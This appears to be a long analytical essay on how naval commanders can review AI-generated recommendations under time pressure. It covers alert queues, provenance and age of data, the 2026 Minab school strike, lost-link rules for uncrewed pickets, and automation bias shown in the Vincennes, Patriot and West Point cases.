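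Offering fewer options for each decision also saves time. Silver and colleagues see an advantage in having more, since AI can generate more courses of action, from more perspectives, than a planning team would. That suits a staff with a day to plan, but an officer with 90 seconds can compare perhaps two. Choosing which two to show settles much of the decision. For example, a list of two ways for the picket to block a boat leaves out hailing it first, and a list of strike aircraft ranked by distance and fuel leaves out not striking. One option should always be to wait, with a note of how long the officer can do so.

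Another option is to alert the officer only when something unusual happens. Silver and colleagues suggest that AI tools flag changes beyond a threshold that people have set, so that analysts need not go through all the data. In a strait, the threshold might be any boat heading for the tanker at more than 25 knots. This can remove most of the queue, but an attacker who approaches at 20 knots triggers no alert, and the officer has no reason to look because a quiet screen seems to mean that all is well. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation raised no alert. Mistakes are harder to notice with exception alerts than with the other methods, which at least show somebody the bad recommendation. Crews who use exception alerts need to make scheduled checks of the unfiltered picture, which uses some of the time saved.

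### More people, firmer rules or a slower machine

Adding a reviewer works well in the model. Two officers sharing the 38 recommendations, each taking the next one when free, reach a decision in about two minutes on average, and only about 7% of decisions come too late. The navy has to find, train and berth the second officer, and both need the authority to decide. Splitting the work can also make it harder to spot connected threats. If one officer sees a boat loitering to the north and the other sees one to the south, neither may notice that the boats are acting together. The officers therefore need to sit side by side or have a third person monitoring the whole situation.

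CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues instead that smaller, AI-enabled staffs should replace traditional ones, which it says are too slow and too vulnerable to attack. The two positions can be reconciled. If software takes over the collecting that used up 97% of analysts' time, a navy can cut its staff and still move some of the freed analysts into checking the software's recommendations. Cutting all of those analysts would leave one tired officer to check recommendations that arrive quickly.

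Pre-authorised rules, or delegation to a subordinate, reduce the number of decisions the officer has to make. If they handle half of the 38, the officer receives 19 an hour, and late decisions fall from 85% to about 17%, provided the remaining decisions still take 90 seconds each. But rules suit easy cases, so the officer keeps the difficult ones. If those take two minutes each, about 40% still come too late.

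RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* argues for making more decisions in advance. Its example is the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had chosen the targets, the weapons and the number of bombs long before the aircraft took off. The article concedes that planning is easier for a few fixed sites watched for years than for a long and changing list, and that no military can script every operation. It is more convincing when it makes the narrower claim that, whatever the pace, there should be a point at which somebody has to confirm that the data are still current. A rule can remove that point, because nobody reviews a case that meets its conditions. The Economist quotes an Israeli analyst who found that civilians had often died because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in. The army rechecked its targets, but not often enough. A standing rule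 for the strait would also need rechecking, for instance when the fishing season opens.

A minimum review time is meant to prevent approval by reflex, but it can do harm when the queue is busy. If it lengthens the average review from 90 seconds to 100, the officer can handle 36 recommendations an hour instead of 40. If 38 arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing. The officer also has to spend the minimum time on trivial cases while a serious one waits, and the delay doesn't ensure that the officer thinks about the case. The requirement makes most sense for actions nobody can undo, such as firing the picket's missile at a boat. Even then, a required task works better than a timer. For example, the officer might have to name the second source that identifies the target.

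The last remedy is to slow the machine down. If the software holds back recommendations until the officer is free, the queue is as long as before, but the officer can't see it. If the software drops the surplus, something other than the officer has decided which recommendations don't matter. Slowing down does help when recommendations are repetitive. A system that issues new advice about the same boat after every radar sweep could instead update a single entry and alert the officer only when the advice changes. Operators should also be able to switch off a source that has become unreliable. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps disabled Maven algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy.

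For the frigate, the easiest measures are showing one entry per boat, ranking entries by time left, and setting rules for routine collision avoidance. Those may be enough on most nights, but the captain should also decide before sailing what happens when they are not. A new recommendation with three ahead of it needs six minutes on average, including its own review, and by then it has expired. So when the count reaches three, the officer could call a second reviewer to the screen, and if it keeps rising, the captain could turn the tanker away from the fishing fleet. Turning away would delay the convoy somewhat, but it would reduce the number of decisions without hiding any.

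## Designing the flow of information, including when links fail

An officer needs to know the evidence behind a recommendation, even when it is the only one on the screen and there is time to think about it. In the strait, the captain read the label "probable attack boat" without learning that the software had derived it from a single camera image taken in the dark.

### What should come with a recommendation

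Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, describe a similar incident on an American aircraft carrier training off Virginia. A junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The software was set to label each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The sailor did not know about this setting, and nothing on the screen explained the label.

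Dorton and Harper collected nine incidents in which people in naval intelligence gained or lost trust in an AI tool. Poor explanation played a part in all five cases of lost trust. In one, a ship's captain couldn't tell whether it was safe to override a navigation tool, because nobody understood how it produced its advice. These nine remembered incidents show what people found missing, but not how common the problem is.

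To judge a recommendation, a commander needs the source and age of each input, the software's confidence in each part of its answer, any evidence against it, what the software left out, and which options it discarded. Without these, the recommendation in the strait might look like this at 02:11:

> Track 14: probable attack boat. Confidence 79%. Send picket to block? Approve / Reject

The captain can accept or refuse this but has no grounds for doing either. A version that the captain could judge might look like this:

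| Part | What the screen shows at 02:11 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Send the picket to block track 14 at least 2 nautical miles from the tanker. It must leave by 02:13. |
| Source and age | Position and speed: scout's radar, 3 seconds old. Label: one image from the scout's night camera, 40 seconds old. List of local fishing boats: 11 days old. |
| Confidence | Position and speed: high. Label: 79% correct in daylight tests, never tested at night. |
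| Evidence against | The boat is showing navigation lights. Its course also leads to the fishing grounds. |
| Left out | No radio call, no second camera, nothing from shore. |
| Options discarded | Turn the tanker away: shallow water to the south. Hail the boat: not compared, because the software ranks only ship movements. |

The captain would probably send the picket in either case, since it can turn back. But with the second version, the captain would also have somebody hail the boat at once, and would not fire based on the label. The second version takes about half a minute to read, though, and the picket has to leave within two minutes. The screen should therefore start with whatever could change the decision, which here is the untested camera and the navigation lights.

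A single confidence figure can mislead by averaging over very different conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven, the US military's targeting software, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The current version may be much better, but an average would still hide any such drop.

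The figure also doesn't give the chance that this boat is hostile. Suppose the software correctly labels 90% of attack boats and wrongly labels 5% of harmless ones. If 1,000 fast boats pass and 10 of them are attack boats, it will flag 9 attack boats and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the boats it flags are attack boats.

The source should identify whoever, or whatever, first observed the fact. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, reports on a human-written analysis that relied on false claims from an AI model. Readers could have learned little about where those claims came from by seeing an analyst's name on the document. Tracing sources also prevents double counting. The scout's label might appear in the scout's own report, on the frigate's display and in a message from the task group, all based on one image.

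How quickly information goes out of date depends on what it describes. A boat at 30 knots covers a nautical mile in two minutes, so if its last known position is two minutes old, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 3 square nautical miles. After four minutes, the circle covers about 13 square nautical miles. A building's recorded location stays accurate, but a report of what the building is used for can go out of date.

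### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base.

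Using satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the building's separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016 and notes an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Any record that still described the building as part of the base was therefore out of date by about ten years or more.

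The account of how the school became a target comes mostly from unnamed officials. People briefed on a preliminary investigation told the Times that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2026). One US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery had not spread widely enough. The staff who prepared targets did not know about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, dates the analyst's note to 2019 and attributes the failure to share it to systems that did not exchange data.

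*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarizes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Several outlets have reported that the intelligence was outdated, and the satellite images are consistent with that. "Ignored" may be too strong a word for the analyst's note, since the people choosing targets apparently never saw it.

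The role of AI is the least certain. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign, but that does not show that Maven picked the school. The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Defense One concluded that Claude doesn't recommend targets.

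Palantir, Maven's main contractor, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. That could be true even if Maven did pass the error on, because software that accurately displays an old record is working as designed. A commander who relies on that record can still strike a school by mistake.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the first two stages of a routine damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week. Nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced that stage. The official said its findings had reached Central Command in April but needed further examination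 because the failures went back years. In late June President Trump was still saying, "I don't think it was us." Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

The public still does not know who failed to verify the data, whether anyone asked for a new comparison of satellite images, or what Maven showed the officers who approved the strike.

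If the officials' account is right, a target file should show when each fact it depends on was last observed, as well as when the file was last edited, because coordinates created in 2026 from a ten-year-old description look new. The file should also list which databases the software searched and which it could not reach. A line reading "no contrary evidence found" would have been misleading if the search never reached the database with the 2019 note. The same applies to no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that was updating them, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date and that staff cuts had stopped the work.

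### Verification that falls behind

Mysyshyn criticised the approval button at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Oliverio reports that witnesses there warned that people have less time to intervene as AI does more to identify and recommend targets. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, similarly told MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, that an emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time for meaningful verification.

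The Minab case supports this only in part. Maven may have helped the military strike 1,000 targets in a day, but the evidence about the school had been available for years. An officer who spent another hour on the same file would probably still have approved the target. As Semafor reported, reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

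Most of that checking can happen before a war. Suppose a headquarters keeps 5,000 possible targets and wants analysts to compare old and new images of each one every year. At half an hour per target, the work would take 2,500 hours, or about one and a half analysts working 1,700 hours a year each. At three hours per target, it would take about nine analysts. Any target not rechecked within the year would drop off the approved list. The yearly check would catch a new fence or playground, but not a family that moved into a building the previous week, so planners would still need a last look at places where people come and go.

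Corrections also have to reach the people using the data. CNN's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, even though commanders who were still striking Iran could have used it to avoid mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Investigators may have good reasons to protect their witnesses, but they can still send out a warning that a certain kind of record is unreliable.

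### Deciding ashore or on the scene

The US Navy gathers much of its information in maritime operations centres, which bring together intelligence, operations and logistics. Posey's *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* describes them as the decision hubs of the navy's numbered fleets. In Nextgov's *Navy ops centers need AI to sift through troves of intel data* (2025), Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, then director of naval intelligence, said the hardest part was fusing all this and choosing which source to trust for targeting. He added that, at the ranges involved, the centre has to keep updating a target's position after finding it.

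When a decision depends on archived records, a shore centre is the better place to make it. Its staff can compare ten years of photographs, consult a lawyer and ask another agency. Nobody aboard the frigate could have found the 2019 note. But a lookout can see navigation lights without a satellite link.

Time also limits what the shore centre can decide. The picket needs three minutes to get into position and the boat reaches the two-mile mark at 02:16, so the order has to go out by 02:13. If the frigate starts briefing the centre at 02:10 and takes a minute, the centre takes two minutes to decide, and the answer takes half a minute to arrive, the picket leaves half a minute too late. The centre could still help by giving the frigate a list of local boats, protected sites and known attack craft before the passage, with a date for each entry.

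Critics of the Navy's plan to fight from these centres worry that commanders at sea will be less able to adapt, especially in the Indo-Pacific, where they can't count on a link. Thomas replied that if orders don't get through, mission command is "the failsafe or the fallback". That is a good answer for a ship whose captain regularly practises deciding without the centre, but it does not help an uncrewed vessel.

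### Why links fail at sea

Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, lists radio silence, the position of satellites, enemy interference and broken equipment as reasons a ship may lose contact without warning, and concludes that AI on a warship must run on the ship's own hardware. Such a system keeps working when the link drops, but its information becomes outdated, so the screen should show when it last received an update.

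Jamming drowns out the wanted signal at the receiver. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the frigate is ten miles from the picket and a jammer of equal power is two miles away, the jamming arrives 25 times as strong as the frigate's signal (10 ÷ 2 = 5, and 5 × 5 = 25). Moving the frigate to within four miles of the picket cuts that to 4 times. Aerials that point at the frigate and radios that change frequency can also help.

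Distance can break a link even without an enemy, because most high-capacity radio links need a nearly straight path and the earth curves. The range in nautical miles is roughly 2.2 times the sum of the square roots of the two aerials' heights in metres. With the frigate's aerial at 25 metres and the picket's at 4, that is 2.2 × (5 + 2), or about 15 nautical miles. Beyond that, the picket needs a satellite or another vessel to relay the signal.

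During radio silence, the commander cuts the link on purpose, because transmitting can reveal the ship's position to an enemy. Without advance notice, the picket can't distinguish this from jamming or the loss of the frigate, so its orders should include any planned silence, such as "no signals until 03:00".

### What the vessel does without its controller

There are five basic lost-link behaviours. Four concern where the vessel goes and who directs it. The fifth, disarming, concerns its weapons and can be combined with any of the others.

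| Behaviour | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a rendezvous | A long loss of contact, or low fuel | The tanker loses its protection, and an enemy can wait along the route |
| Loiter | A short loss in open water | The vessel burns fuel and is easy to find, board or ram |
| Continue the task | A task whose mistakes are easy to undo | The situation changes and the order no longer fits |
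| Hand over to another controller | An authorised ship is within range | Two ships give orders, or an enemy poses as one of them |
| Disarm | Loss of contact with any armed vessel | An enemy can switch off the weapons with a jammer |

A captain can use these in sequence. The picket might lock its missiles as soon as it detects the loss, then keep blocking the boat until its order ends at 02:45, while listening for an authorised successor. After that it would loiter at a safe point, then return. Fuel sets the latest time to leave. Suppose the picket has ten hours of fuel at 12 knots, the rendezvous is 48 nautical miles away, and the captain wants two hours in reserve. The passage takes four hours, so the picket has to start back within four hours (10 − 4 − 2).

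This sequence would have helped in the strait, where the link dropped at 02:13 and the picket turned away at 02:14. If the crew had known that the lost-link setting was "continue", they could have ruled out that the picket was turning towards a rendezvous. They would still have had to consider a fishing boat, a fault or interference. A coloured light that the picket shows whenever it has lost its link would also have helped, as long as it didn't reveal the picket's position to an enemy.

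### If the controlling ship sinks

The Theodore Roosevelt deployment led Shephard to ask what happens to uncrewed vessels if an enemy sinks the ship controlling them. The picket can detect only that the signals have stopped. Suppose the task group also has a destroyer 12 miles from the picket, and the squadron that owns the picket keeps a watch ashore. The frigate sends a signal every 30 seconds, and the picket treats the link as lost after 90 seconds without one. A succession order might then run as follows.

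| Time since last contact | Who may take control | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 seconds | Frigate's captain | Give any order within the standing limits |
| 90 seconds to 5 minutes | Frigate's captain, if the link returns | Resume control; missiles stay locked until the captain unlocks them |
| 5 to 20 minutes | Destroyer's captain | Move the picket, and approve a shot after identifying the target afresh |
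| After 20 minutes | Destroyer's captain, or the shore watch if the destroyer does not respond | The destroyer's captain as before; the shore watch may move the picket or recall it, but not fire |
| No controller before fuel runs short | Nobody | The picket returns with its missiles locked |

Five minutes is a long wait if the destroyer's crew has already seen the frigate sink. The task group commander could shorten it with a coded message declaring the frigate lost.

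The frigate may also be afloat and only jammed, in which case two captains could both give the picket orders. To prevent this, each transfer of control can raise a control number by one, and the picket can obey only the authenticated holder of the highest number. Suppose the frigate holds number 1 and the destroyer takes over with number 2. When the frigate's link comes back, the picket rejects the frigate's orders and reports that the destroyer is in control. The frigate's captain can then ask for the picket back. If the crew has abandoned the frigate and an enemy might board it, the task group commander should also cancel the frigate's codes.

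Succession to control is separate from succession to command. The next most senior officer may take command of the escort but be aboard a ship that lacks the right radio, the right codes or a trained operator, so the plan should record which ships can actually control the picket. The new controller will also know less than the frigate's captain did, so the picket should carry a short handover record listing its current order, fuel, missiles and tracks, and the age of each item.

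When the link fails, any permission that is safe only while somebody can withdraw it should end. Approval to fire should end if the missile has not yet launched, even if the captain gave it seconds earlier. So should permission to jam, to enter another country's waters, or to go closer to a vessel than the standing limit allows. The new controller has to grant each of these again. The order to block track 14 can continue until 02:45, and the duty to avoid collisions never ends.

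### Stranded weapons and jammed ones

An armed system that has lost contact can do harm that nobody intended. *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) reports an account by General Anil Chauhan, India's former Chief of Defence Staff, of an Indian loitering munition, a weapon that circles while looking for a target. Chauhan said that it went searching for radars near Sargodha in Pakistan, ran out of fuel and may have hit the Kirana Hills by accident. Indian coverage associates the area with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Chauhan blamed a lack of fuel, not a lost link, but a weapon with no controller could end its flight the same way. A picket can also drift ashore or fall into enemy hands with its missiles aboard.

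Locking the weapons whenever the link drops creates the opposite danger. If a group has ten pickets with four missiles each, one jammer that cuts all ten links puts 40 missiles out of use. An enemy who knows about the lock has a strong reason to build that jammer. A commander who depends on those missiles would then have spent a great deal on vessels that the enemy can disarm by jamming.

Relays, closer stationing and a nearby successor should come first, because they reduce this danger without letting any vessel fire on its own. A jammed picket can still block a boat, or report what it saw once the link returns. If these measures are not enough, a commander in open ocean could allow pickets to fire at incoming missiles for, say, 20 minutes after losing contact, within an area that friendly aircraft have been told to avoid. This is easier to justify where there are no airliners or fishing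 boats, and where the crewed ships could be lost without the pickets' fire.

In the strait, with dozens of fishermen nearby, the captain would keep the rule that autonomous forces can't fire without a link. The frigate can make up some of the lost firepower by moving closer to the tanker.

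## Teaching commanders when to rely on the machine

A screen that shows its evidence helps only if the officers reading it know how far to rely on the machine. In the strait, on the same night and with the same equipment, the captain relied on the machine too much when accepting an untested label, while the officer of the watch relied on it too little and wanted to ignore even the scout's correct radar track.

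### Calibrated trust and its two failures

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the London think tank RUSI, uses "trust" only for expectations about how a system will perform. In this sense, a captain can trust the radar's position for a boat but distrust the software's label for it.

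Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice. Making officers more suspicious of the machine in general can reduce the first error while increasing the second, because it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. Suppose software makes 80 recommendations by day, 78 of them correct, and 20 at night, 12 of them correct. An officer who accepts them all follows 10 wrong recommendations. If a lecture on the faults of AI leads the officer to reject every second recommendation, whatever it says, the officer will follow only about 5 wrong ones but reject about 45 correct ones.

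An officer who knows that the software is weak at night can do better by accepting its daytime advice and checking its nighttime advice against another source. If those checks are reliable, the officer misses only the 2 daytime errors and rejects no correct advice. So training has to teach crews when the machine tends to fail, because teaching them to trust it more or less overall only trades accepting wrong advice for rejecting correct advice, or the reverse.

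International policy concentrates on automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote passages from a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, and from a draft text by UN negotiators. Both passages call for measures against automation bias, and neither mentions aversion. This may be partly because people generally blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act, but a captain who dismisses a correct missile warning can lose the ship.

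### What Aegis showed aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Accounts differ on what the ship's Aegis combat system showed. In the first official version, the aircraft was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

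The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports neither version. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, but it correctly recorded Flight 655's steady climb inside the air corridor and its transponder code in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use.

The crew labelled the airliner an F-14, an Iranian fighter, because an operator briefly saw a Mode II code on a separate indicator. Only military aircraft use this code. The operator had selected the airliner's track at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, but as the plane flew away, the indicator kept receiving signals from the range of the airport. Investigators think it picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The main system never linked a Mode II code to the flight, but the operator announced a possible F-14 over the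 internal circuit and a colleague added the label to the large screen.

The crew made one check that could have corrected the mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show he had heard.

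In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The large screen could not show live altitude, but the captain's air-defence adviser didn't check the console in front of him, which did. The adviser testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack because he was already sure he was watching an F-14.

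The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because Aegis gave the crew no advice to reject. They believed a stray reading from one instrument, and then each other, without reading the better data.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much this mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's own data. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude would have been decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and an attacker could have struck from the aircraft's true height.

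The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the same aircraft to be no threat. But the aircraft was not flying towards Sides, and Sides, unlike Vincennes, was not fighting gunboats. The captain of Vincennes had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, in the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews made nearly the opposite mistake. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both crew. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In a second shootdown, the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic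 missile, and the pilot died.

Overtrust was only one of the causes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that this equipment had probably lost power while appearing normal to the crew. The British inquiry also cited the criteria Patriot used to classify targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

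There is good evidence that training had encouraged crews to rely on the system. The board found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had taught operators to trust its software, an approach that would suit heavy missile attacks. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft. The general in charge of air defence artillery worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

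John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew can still intervene but doesn't know when it should.

Telling crews to trust the display more might have helped aboard Vincennes, but it would have made the Patriot problem worse. Better training also has limits. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that choices made during software development were central to both accidents. He thinks the Army could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction by improving its own culture and structure, because the fault lay in a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software.

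### Why most alarms can be false

Patriot crews also had to pick out a few hostile targets among many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to only about one for every 20,000 flights, but Breaking Defense counts just 11 Patriot launches, so two in eleven brought down friendly aircraft.

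The frigate's attack-boat labels had the same problem. A full count also shows how reliable such software is when it gives no warning. Suppose that 2% of the contacts in a strait are hostile, and that the software is right 95% of the time about both hostile and harmless ones. For 1,000 contacts, the results would be:

| | Software warns | Software gives no warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
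| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 warnings are real, or about 28%. When the software gives no warning, it is right 931 times out of 932. An officer who hears "95% accurate" and treats every warning as an attack will be wrong 49 times. But an officer who ignores the warnings after repeated false alarms will dismiss correct warnings about 19 of the 20 attackers.

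A second source helps a great deal. If a lookout is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the software, they will confirm about 17 of the 19 real warnings and about 5 of the 49 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed warnings will be real. That is enough to justify moving the picket, but not enough by itself to justify firing. A second night camera would add less than the lookout, because darkness might mislead both cameras in the same way.

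How much crews should rely on the software also depends on the situation. If intelligence suggests that an attack is under way and 20% of contacts are hostile, the same software gives 190 real warnings and 40 false ones, so 83% of its warnings are real. Crews could practise adjusting their reliance by working through the same set of alarms twice, once for a quiet fishing night and once for a night with a credible attack warning.

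### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or younger, taken from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

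Each participant had to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of these rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

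The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Regression estimate: follows the advice when it is wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

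The percentages in the second and fourth rows differ because they are shares of different totals. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. If half the rounds had wrong advice, as the design implies, cadets followed it in 20 of 258 rounds (7.8%) and civilians in 143 of 796 (18.0%). The regression uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it, which changes the figures only slightly, to 8.3% and 18.2%. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

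The two groups looked the same when the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice, and that the two problems may need separate remedies.

That conclusion is plausible, but the rejection figures are weak evidence for it. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The table counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right the first time, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the adviser.

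The practice scores, which averaged 77% for cadets and 52% for civilians, allow a rough correction. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, correct advice contradicted cadets about 59 times and civilians about 382 times. Cadets changed their answer in 29 of those cases, or about half, and civilians in 78, or about a fifth. The true figures could be quite different, since the practice rounds had no time limit. Still, the cadets may also have been considerably better at accepting good advice, which the published percentages would not show.

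The finding on wrong advice is firmer, but it comes from cadets, few of whom are likely to have run an operations room, and a 12-minute survey does not reproduce fatigue or fear. Chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys, although Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about AI. The experiment also didn't test whether a machine's failure to flag a threat leads people to miss it.

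The study also does not show that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students and they choose to apply, so cadets may have differed from other people before their training began. In the regression, knowing more about AI did not predict who resisted wrong advice.

### What training and design can change

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended that live missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes close to simulated attackers. The Vincennes had left one exercise early to deploy and had missed two others meant to prepare crews for the Gulf, but the investigation still judged its training adequate. Patriot crews would have benefited from long sessions with many friendly aircraft and very few missiles. For the frigate, the obvious gap in training is practice with a lost link.

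Drills should also include cases in which the machine is right and looks wrong, such as a radar track of a boat that the lookout can't see. If every drill ends with the software making a mistake, crews will learn to overrule it. Instructors can guard against this by keeping separate scores for wrong advice accepted and correct advice rejected. (They can also plant errors without warning, but that is mainly a way of testing a crew.)

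Operators ashore probably need more of this practice. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research relevant to uncrewed ships, notes that these operators lose "ship sense", the knowledge a sailor gets from feeling the vessel move and seeing the water around it. They have fewer ways to notice that the automation is wrong. The review recommends training for both normal and emergency conditions. Lynch's *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (2025) also gives a set of design and training principles, and one of its themes is developing operators' expectations of the automation.

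Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested can also change how much they rely on it. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians' rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it did not help the cadets. A statement about testing is useful only if it is true and the tests took place in similar conditions. For example, "extensively tested" would have misled the frigate's captain if all the tests had been in daylight.

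Another method is to have officers make their own judgement before they see the advice. Every West Point participant did this, so the study cannot show whether it helps. It would probably make disagreements between officer and machine visible and prompt a check. But people may defend an answer once they have given it, even against good advice. The method also takes time, though on the frigate the lookout could describe the boat before anyone mentions the software's label, which would take none of the captain's time. Aboard Vincennes, four people came to believe that the airliner was descending, and investigators could not establish whether they had reached that belief independently.

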